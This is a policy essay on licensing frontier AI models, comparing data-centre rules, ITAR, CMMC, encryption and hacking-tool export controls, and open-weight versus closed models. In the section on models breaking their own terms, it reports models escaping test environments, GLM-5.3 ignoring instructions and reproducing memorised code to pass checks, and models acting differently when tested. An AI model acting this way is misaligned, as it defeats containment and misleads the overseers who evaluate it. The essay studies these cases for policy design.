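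Britain is closer to binding rules. It designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add legal duties. The government introduced the bill in November 2025 (Mondaq, *Data And Cyber School*, 2026), and it was still before Parliament in October 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would cover data centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if the company uses the site only for its own needs. Operators would have to manage security risks and report serious incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

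The bill's one-megawatt threshold would cover sites that would need roughly nine years to train a frontier model with H100 chips. The bill is meant to keep services running, and a small data centre may serve a hospital. The government resisted adding an AI "kill switch" to the bill, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Later regulations would set out the detailed duties.

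Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says that Britain is following the EU's NIS2 Directive by covering data centres. NIS2 already applies to most medium-sized and large data centre and cloud companies in Europe. They must register, manage security risks, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A fuller report is due within 72 hours. For the most important companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive does not list AI model development as a sector, so a developer that rents all its computers may fall outside it, although the AI Act requires such a developer to secure its most capable models.

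Singapore has gone furthest towards licensing data centres. On 7 October 2026 its parliament passed a bill under which about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres will need a licence, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules with the passing of new Bill* (Lee, 2026). The regulator can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10% of their turnover in Singapore. The law is meant to improve the centres' security, resilience and energy efficiency, and a licence does not depend on the abilities of the models they run.

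## What controls on defence goods suggest

Unlike licences for reactors and data centres, which apply to places, American controls on defence goods apply to an item and the knowledge needed to make it, wherever either goes. This makes them relevant to model weights, which a thief could copy. The government has also tried to control software this way, but it gave up most of its controls on encryption and had to narrow its planned rule on hacking tools before it could take effect.

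### The munitions list

The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, whose 21 categories include firearms, missiles and military spacecraft. Its rules for listed items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter than the dual-use rules that the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic. Stony Brook University tells its researchers that nothing on the list may leave the country without a licence or an exemption, and that neither is available for countries under an arms embargo. Any larger product that contains a listed part also falls under ITAR.

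Foreign buyers have sometimes responded to American export controls by avoiding American parts. In 1999 Congress moved commercial satellites to the munitions list. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space then sold satellites that Chinese rockets could launch because, it said, they contained no ITAR-controlled parts. Congress relented in a law that took effect in January 2013 and let the president move most commercial satellites back to the dual-use list.

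A company that makes defence articles must register with the State Department every year, even if it sells only to American customers. Registration costs at least $3,000 and gives no right to export. ICPA (2012), an association of trade compliance staff, explains that a company needs a licence, an approved agreement or an exemption to export.

A licence usually covers a particular shipment or transfer. If an American company will give a foreign partner ongoing help, such as teaching the partner's engineers to repair a radar, the two sign a technical assistance agreement. The agreement states what the American company will share, with whom and for how long, and the State Department must approve it before the work starts.

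The controls also cover technical data, which eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines as information, such as drawings and blueprints, required to design, develop or produce a defence article. Information in the public domain is not technical data, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*.

### One engineer and one drawing

Suppose an Arizona company that makes missile guidance parts hires a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa. She needs a drawing of one part. The part is on the munitions list, so the drawing is technical data.

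The company then checks her immigration status. ITAR treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum much like citizens, but she is none of these. So the company needs the State Department's approval to show her the drawing in Arizona, just as it would to send the drawing to Brazil (Lexaris reproduces the rule).

Under the text on CustomsMobile, the company is treated as exporting the drawing to every country where she has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. If she had been a Chinese citizen as a child, the department would normally refuse, because China is under an arms embargo. Under the dual-use rules, only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts.

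The company applies with her passport, CV, job description and a list of the data she needs. The State Department, which often asks the Defense Department for advice, may approve the drawing but exclude the guidance software.

The company also writes a technology control plan for keeping her within the terms of the licence. She might get a different-coloured badge and an account that opens only approved folders. Her colleagues learn what they may discuss with her, and one named employee keeps the records. The licence lasts for up to four years or until her work permit expires, and moving her to another missile programme would need new approval. The company can close her account when she leaves, but she will still know what she learned there.

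An AI developer could adopt much of this for the staff who handle its weights. ITAR's allowance for encryption would also be useful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.55 Access Information* (2022), being able to reach suitably encrypted data does not count as receiving it. A foreign technician would not need a licence to maintain servers that hold encrypted weights, provided the technician could not decrypt them.

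The rule on past citizenship would do more damage in AI. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, so ITAR would not affect them, but a developer could lose some of its best staff over a nationality they gave up years ago.

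### Clearing the company

ITAR does not by itself give anyone access to classified information. A company needs a facility clearance for that, and a government agency or an already cleared company must sponsor it for work that requires such access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company and its ownership, and the company's senior managers need personal clearances.

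The company has to report foreign shareholders with 5% or more of its voting shares, as well as foreign directors, loans and income. If a foreign investor has no right to a board seat, a board resolution that denies it access to secrets may be enough. A foreign owner in full control may have to hand its voting rights to American citizens whom the government has cleared. The owner still receives the profits but can no longer run the business.

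These rules would suit AI developers better than a ban on foreign money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted investment from Gulf state funds, and a clearance office would ask what rights came with the shares. Developers may also come to need clearances, because a developer without cleared staff cannot learn in detail how its model did on the government's classified benchmark.

### Certifying contractors' computers

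Most defence contractors handle sensitive information that is not classified. The Defense Department has long required them to protect it, but in 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not doing this consistently. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors meet their existing security requirements.

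| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The Defense Department, every three years |

The phase-in began on 10 November 2025 and was to take three years. The first phase relied on self-assessment, and the second was to bring in outside assessors a year later. The department estimated an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, but preparation costs extra. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company with five employees, told a House hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and the assessment (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors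 Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

In December 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations with 633 certified assessors. By August 2026 there were more than 110 organisations and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the body that accredits them. About 2,000 contractors had a Level 2 certificate by then. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes a consultant who estimated that about 100,000 needed one.

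The shortage of assessors does not fully explain the gap. ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* calculated that assessors had capacity for 1,496 certifications in February but completed only 125, because too few contractors were ready. The company sells compliance services, so it has an interest in urging contractors to prepare. But even at full capacity, over the three years that a certificate lasts, the assessors could have handled only

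1,496 × 36 ≈ 54,000 companies,

or about half of those the consultant counted. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors.

On 13 July the department suspended the second phase, and the suspension was still in force in November. The War Department (2026) cited the shortage of assessors and the cost to small businesses. DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested the requirements would drive many companies out of defence work. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a memo required officials to remove outside assessments even from existing contracts. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause.

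The Cyber AB objects that contractors' self-assessments have already failed once. The organisation depends on certification for its existence, but the inspector general's findings support its objection. So does a case from November, in which two related contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had neglected security duties and submitted inaccurate assessments. The alleged false claims for payment began in January 2018, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), so the threat of a lawsuit had evidently not prompted a correction for years.

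Demand for certificates continued despite the pause. In a survey by Redspin, an assessment company, 78.2% of contractors were continuing towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the main contractors planned to relax what they asked of their suppliers, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Small firms can therefore still have to pay for certification after a government lifts the requirement, because the contractors they supply may continue to ask for it.

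A scheme for frontier developers would need far fewer assessors, because only a handful of companies would qualify. But it could repeat another of CMMC's problems. Small contractors complained at the House hearing that officials and large contractors mark too much information as sensitive. A machine shop may then have to secure a whole package of drawings because of one detail that nobody can remove. Model weights are easy to label, but if an AI authority also labelled everything connected with training methods, every supplier that received a labelled document would have to pay to secure it.

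### Encryption

Until 1996 the munitions list covered most encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and for decades the main users of strong encryption had been armies and diplomats. In the 1990s banks, shops and makers of web browsers began to need it too.

From 1992 the government readily approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so an attacker who tries r keys a second needs at most

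t = 2^n / r

seconds to find it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed a 40-bit key lasts at most 12 seconds and a 56-bit key about nine days. The 128-bit keys in the American versions of browsers would have outlasted the universe. American companies were thus selling foreigners a product that a moderately rich criminal could break.

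The controls could not keep strong encryption from spreading, because the methods were public and the programs were small. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, an email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which readers could take abroad and scan. EPIC's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* reproduces older rules under which a traveller who carried technical data only in their head did not count as exporting it.

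Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials answered that it was a munition and that he needed a licence. He challenged the controls in court in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech, and then that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, partly because it set no deadline for officials to decide and gave applicants no prompt court review.

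By then President Clinton had moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Patel ruled against the new rules as well in 1997, and an appeals panel upheld her decision by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government changed the rules again before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. Bernstein's case had helped to make the government loosen its rules, but it left no binding precedent for a developer of AI models to rely on.

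Under the rules of January 2000, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could publish encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government.

Foreign companies had developed encryption products in the intervening years. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries outside the United States. Support for the weak keys also remained after the controls ended. In 2015, security researchers found that more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted "export-grade" keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. This exposed American users to a weakness that their government had once required in exported products.

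The controls delayed the routine use of strong encryption in popular products for several years. This probably helped American intelligence agencies, though outsiders cannot measure by how much.

### Hacking tools

The 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each writes and applies its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that spied on dissidents, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined this as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to take data or make the device run someone else's instructions. The entry controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and the technology for developing it.

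The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the department would normally have refused licences for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker.

Security researchers objected that the plan would hinder the people who fix such flaws. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a fault in a German company's program. She writes a short piece of code to prove that the fault is real and explains how it works. Her explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, so she might have to wait for a licence before warning the only company that could repair the program. She might need another to discuss it with a foreign colleague at the next desk. Google expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Later in 2015, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking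 contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties under Japan's version of the rule.

The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the proposal. American officials went back to the other Wassenaar members, who in December 2017 exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack. The department published a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Companies can send the controlled tools to most countries without applying for a licence. They generally have to apply if they are sending the tools to government customers in countries that raise security concerns, or if they know that the customer will use the tools on a computer without its owner's permission.

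This definition depends much more on the user and the purpose than on what the software can do, because defenders and attackers use the same techniques. After the Wassenaar entry, the United States took more than eight years to produce a rule that security companies could accept. The Commerce Department could have avoided much of the delay by consulting them before writing the first version.

How well a narrow rule works still depends on the authority that applies it. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a licence to export worldwide, then withdrew it in 2016, a year after leaked files revealed the company's customers. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists. It approved exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware was later found on the phones of journalists and activists.

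### Whether frontier models are closer to weapons

Missile parts suit export controls because few factories make them, most customers are governments, and 35 supplier countries follow common guidelines for missile exports. Encryption met none of these conditions, since any competent programmer could write it and businesses everywhere wanted it.

In some respects, frontier models are closer to missile parts than to encryption software. In the 1990s protesters printed a working encryption program on a T-shirt, but a frontier model's weights may run to terabytes, and only a handful of companies can afford to train one. Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it, while models have broken into other organisations' computers. A developer that keeps its weights can refuse a customer or cut one off, which PGP's creator could never do. Since developers already vet the users of their strongest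 hacking tools, an export office would know who those users are.

The resemblance is weaker for a model's other uses. A missile maker might have a few dozen customers, but millions of people use a frontier model to write letters and fix software. If the State Department put such a model on the munitions list, the department's rule on components could bring a hospital's records system containing a copy of it under ITAR. A narrower control on models that can find software flaws would hinder defenders, as the 2015 proposal would have done.

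The supplier countries are not aligned either. China, where companies publish the weights of some of the strongest open models, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia does, and because members decide by consensus, it has been able to block new entries to the control lists since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and its allies have worked around this by separately adopting matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. They could do the same for unpublished frontier weights, but a Chinese developer could still supply the customers they refused.

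Defence controls are therefore more useful for protecting unpublished weights, which few people handle, than for deciding who may use a model. If the government also wanted to restrict a model's hacking abilities, it could start with the 2021 rule and from the outset exempt reporting and fixing flaws.

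## Where the comparisons fail for AI

Licences for reactors and defence goods rely on physical constraints. Reactor fuel is scarce and heavy, few factories can make missile parts, and neither can escape from storage on its own. AI models lack some of these constraints from the start and lose most of the others if the developer publishes the weights.

| Property | Reactor | Missile part | Encryption software | Closed model behind an API | Open-weight model |
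|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs scarce fuel | Needs a factory | Free | Free for a thief who reaches the weights | Free for everyone |
| Substitutes | Few | Few | Many, worldwide | Few at the frontier; open rivals follow within months | Other open models and modified copies |
| Stated use | Generating power | A particular weapon | Keeping any data secret | None | None |
| Change after approval | Slow | Slow | Regular updates | Whenever the developer chooses | Whenever any user chooses |
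| Can break the terms by itself | No | No | No | Yes, but the developer can stop it | Yes, and the developer cannot stop it |
| Harm before release | Little before fuel loading | Mostly at the factory or test site | Little | Possible during internal use | Possible during internal use |
| Record of use | Operator's logs | Export papers | None | Developer's logs | None, unless the user or host keeps one |
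| Withdrawal | The regulator can close it | The supplier can stop deliveries | Impossible | The developer can switch it off | Impossible |

Closed models still have some of the features that make the older regimes work. Few companies supply the strongest models, and they keep records of use and can end access. In June, two models went offline worldwide because of one letter from the Commerce Department. Records also help outsiders reconstruct a failure. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its models' break-ins for an initial eight weeks, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

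The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control permanently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban a customer, improve a safeguard or withdraw the model, and that users can often remove the refusals the model was trained to give. The same loss of control also has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier or government can switch it off overnight.

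### Copying

Nuclear inspectors can detect theft by comparing stocks over time. The material unaccounted for is

M = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 1,025 left. Then 25 kilograms are unaccounted for, roughly the amount that the International Atomic Energy Agency considers enough for a bomb. Measurement errors complicate the result, but a large theft leaves a gap in the accounts.

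A thief who copies a model leaves the original files in place, so a later stocktake will find nothing missing. The developer has to notice the copying as it happens. Nuclear power companies need fresh fuel every year or two, so a government that supplies them can apply pressure by threatening to withhold the next delivery. Model weights don't run out, so a customer who already has a copy doesn't need another.

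According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, in June 2026. At one byte per parameter, its weights fit on a portable drive.

Governments can count the chips needed to run the model, but ten Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold GLM-5.2 with a little room to spare. Renting all ten would cost $25 an hour at $2.50 per chip, and ten is far below the threshold of about 758 chips in November's export rule. Chip controls can therefore hinder someone who wants to run thousands of copies, but not a criminal who needs only one. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

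### How soon a substitute arrives

Refusing someone a closed model achieves less if that person can soon download an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its general capability index, the gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to its *Open-weight models*, the group's estimate in October 2025 was around three months, so the lag had not been shrinking.

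The lag is usually longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tests of cyber skills as closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so it is unclear from their figures whether the lag grew between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

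Less than five months after Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, anyone could download a model that nearly matched it on one hacking test. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its security controls. Anthropic then compared the two models on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a single benchmark does not show that the models are equal in general.

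If an equivalent open model appears five months into a customer's five-year ban from a closed model, the ban keeps the customer from having those abilities for only five months. For the remaining 55 months, the customer loses some convenience and any later improvements to the closed model.

Those improvements can be large. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. Independent testing also placed the newer GLM-5.3 a few points behind the leading closed models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A licence for the strongest closed models therefore still controls access to some abilities that no downloadable model has.

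Tests can overstate how much more help an attacker would get from closed models than from open ones. In its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI tested American closed models with their safeguards switched off, although the public versions keep them on. An attacker with an ordinary account may therefore get less help from a more capable closed model than from a weaker open one without working safeguards.

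The lag may also grow. Some developers have trained their models on the output of closed ones, and in October Anthropic reported that people were trying to copy Claude this way on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded with measures that included preventing users from altering a conversation's history. A licence that made developers vet their largest customers might slow this copying, though nobody has shown how much this would lengthen the lag.

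Chinese companies have also begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released the newest version of its main Qwen model without the weights. They did so after China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft would also restrict exports of models that were trained on sensitive data and either have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). Exporters have had to register such exports since 16 October, while the ministry considers the draft (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

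But the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some open-source exports. In July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance these goals. An American authority cannot assume that China will either stop or continue publishing strong models.

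The US government has done little about the Chinese weights already in circulation. In November it was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but had not restricted that use, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A ban would hurt many American businesses that build on these models. In July, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, urged Washington not to curb open models. According to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had never advocated a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models before release. Washington could impose such tests on American developers, but it could control downloads of foreign developers' models only indirectly, for example through American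 cloud companies.

### General abilities and frequent changes

A reactor licence can list the accidents the operator must guard against because the reactor has a known purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no specific stated use.

In cybersecurity, separating good uses from bad ones is particularly difficult. Firefox's developers publish the code for security fixes before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A fix shows where the flaw was, so the skill needed to understand the fix also helps an attacker exploit the flaw.

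A licence can still distinguish between users and between stages of an attack. Developers' trusted access programmes already do this, and recent models from Tencent and Moonshot suggest that companies can weaken some offensive skills while improving defensive ones. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balanced cost and effectiveness well but could not eliminate the risk. A user with the model's weights could also try to train the missing skills back in.

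Models also change faster than most licensed products. In May, about a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version of it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A certificate based on the first version would already have understated the model's capabilities.

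The change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 took about two months. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai says the new cyber abilities came from further training in longer and more varied tasks, as Baptista and Chen report. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. An authority that approved the base model and never reviewed later versions would have missed this new ability.

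Older regimes do not require fresh approval for every change. Under an American nuclear rule, a reactor's operator may modify the plant without prior approval if the change meets certain criteria, one of which is that it does not increase the likelihood of accidents more than minimally. American law also lets makers of medical devices get planned software changes approved in advance. An AI authority could similarly allow small updates to a hosted model and require new tests after further training or the addition of powerful tools. But a nuclear operator can analyse most changes on paper, while an AI developer usually has to retest the model to learn what a change did. This approach would not work for an open-weight model, because the person changing it may not have applied for any licence.

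### A model that breaks its own terms

A licence holder normally decides whether to obey the licence's conditions. But a company that runs AI agents may intend to obey them and still breach them, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when their models left test environments.

Open-weight models can also disregard instructions. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory when looking for flaws. The model repeatedly reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). An examiner who checked only the answers would have passed it. Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, though Ding and Anderson report that it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

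Governments have some experience of licensing things that act by themselves. In Britain, anyone who wants to keep a tiger needs a licence from the local council. A vet must inspect the premises first, and the keeper must carry insurance. The conditions apply only to the keeper, who must provide a strong enough cage and is responsible if it fails.

The same approach suits hosted AI agents. A licence could require working network barriers, constant monitoring and someone with authority to stop a run, and it could hold the developer responsible for escapes regardless of intent. But AI models, unlike tigers, can get much better at escaping within months, so a sandbox that held one model may not hold the next. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. If an individual runs an open-weight agent on rented computers, there may be no containment at all, and investigators may struggle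 to find out who was supposed to provide it.

### Use before release

American law requires a licence even for a university research reactor that will never sell electricity, because the danger begins with the fuel. An AI model can become dangerous before release, when its developer connects it to tools, as happened with the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Internal use can also speed up AI research. Suppose an unreleased model lets a developer's researchers do two months' work in one. If the authority takes three months to review the model for release, they complete six months' work in that time. The developer loses revenue while it waits, but customers and outside safety researchers fall further behind what it can do privately. A slow release review could therefore increase the risk from internal use, which the review does not cover.

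A government could instead license the site or the activity, or let officials suspend internal use, as the FRONTIER Act would. Requiring permission for each internal version would be unworkable, because one training run can produce dozens. Standing conditions on network access, monitoring and the reporting of escapes would interrupt research less. These conditions matter even more when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the authority can impose them only before publication.

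### The argument that licensing cannot work

In 2023 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case against licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so governments would have to watch the data centres where people train models. But the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. For image recognition, it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. To keep up, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance and close international cooperation. A licence for only the largest training runs might be easier to enforce, but they write that it would "at most, buy a few years of time".

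Their example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the prices they cite, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, training would have cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so their estimate of less than $1 million holds only with a price near the bottom of the range or a bulk discount. Either way, thousands of companies could have afforded it.

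Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control. If thousands of apps used the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. A few developers would also gain great influence over what people may say to chatbots and perhaps over what they believe. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the lobbying for licences as an attempt at regulatory capture. They preferred that a varied group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and evaluate the leading models.

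Later events support much of the first half. Capable open models now follow closed ones within months, so "a few years" was too long an estimate. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year, and nobody can monitor every home computer. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skills through further training of an existing model, which a rule aimed at huge new training runs could miss.

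But the most capable models are still expensive, and few companies can build them. The June controls also showed that a government can very quickly make a domestic developer of hosted models comply, without monitoring data centres. This weakens the claim that licensing is infeasible for domestic hosted models, though not for open models published abroad.

The evidence on concentration is also mixed. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 all lost it at the same time in June, the kind of shared failure Narayanan and Kapoor feared. The charge of regulatory capture looks weaker now that OpenAI opposes clearance before release as a lasting rule and has signed a letter against curbs on open models. The two halves of the argument also conflict, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not protect incumbents. They can both be true if law-abiding start-ups stay out of the market while criminals and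 foreign developers ignore the rule. That outcome is plausible, and it would have the drawbacks of licensing with few of the benefits.

### Spending on defence instead

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* favours resilience, or preparing society to withstand misuse, over trying to stop the technology from spreading. A well-protected server resists attackers equally well whether they use a licensed model, a stolen one or a free download. RUSI worries that attention to frontier models draws effort away from basic protections such as secure logins, training to spot fraudulent emails and checks on software suppliers.

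AISI's results do not rule out this approach. Its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-defended company. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, another expert quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Open models help attackers too. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

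Resilience is a weaker substitute for licensing in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, but the first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. AISI warns that its measurements of the cyber lag don't measure the lag in other fields. If an open model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a few months' warning might not be enough to prepare.

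### The value of delay

Licensing and resilience can work together, because a licence gives defenders time to act. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period. How much it is worth depends on how quickly defenders use it. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months, the share still vulnerable after L months is

s = 2^(−L/h).

If a licence lengthens the lag from four months to six, the vulnerable share of software that updates quickly, with h equal to two months, halves from 25% to 12.5%. For hospital equipment or industrial controls, with h equal to twelve months, the share falls only from 79% to 71%, and funding faster repairs would achieve more than the two extra months. Z.ai's two-week delay would cut the share by about 16% for the quickly updated software and 3% for the equipment and controls. The company also warned organisations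 about flaws during its review, but this helps only those that repair them before the release. The formula leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which make any single delay less useful.

Delay is worth most before an irreversible step. Suppose an authority thinks a model has a 90% chance of bringing benefits worth 10 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. Three months of study would reveal which, at a cost of 1 in lost benefits:

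publish the weights now: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

study first, then publish only if safe: 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1

If the developer instead hosts the model and withdraws it at the first sign of trouble, the harm might be limited to 5:

host now, withdraw if harmful: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

With these invented numbers, the authority should make the open-weight developer wait but let the hosted model launch. The answer would change if the harm came too suddenly for withdrawing the hosted model to help, or if three months of tests could not settle the question. It would also change if an equally capable open model were already available, because holding back a second one would give up most of the benefit but prevent little harm.

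For the same reason, a restriction on a closed model should lapse or come up for review when a comparable open model appears. Once attackers could download a model with similar skills, a permanent restriction on Mythos Preview's would mainly inconvenience defenders. Delaying a release also achieves little if defenders cannot use the model in the meantime. Project Glasswing gave them a head start. By contrast, the June controls initially took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find flaws, in the same week that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to everyone.
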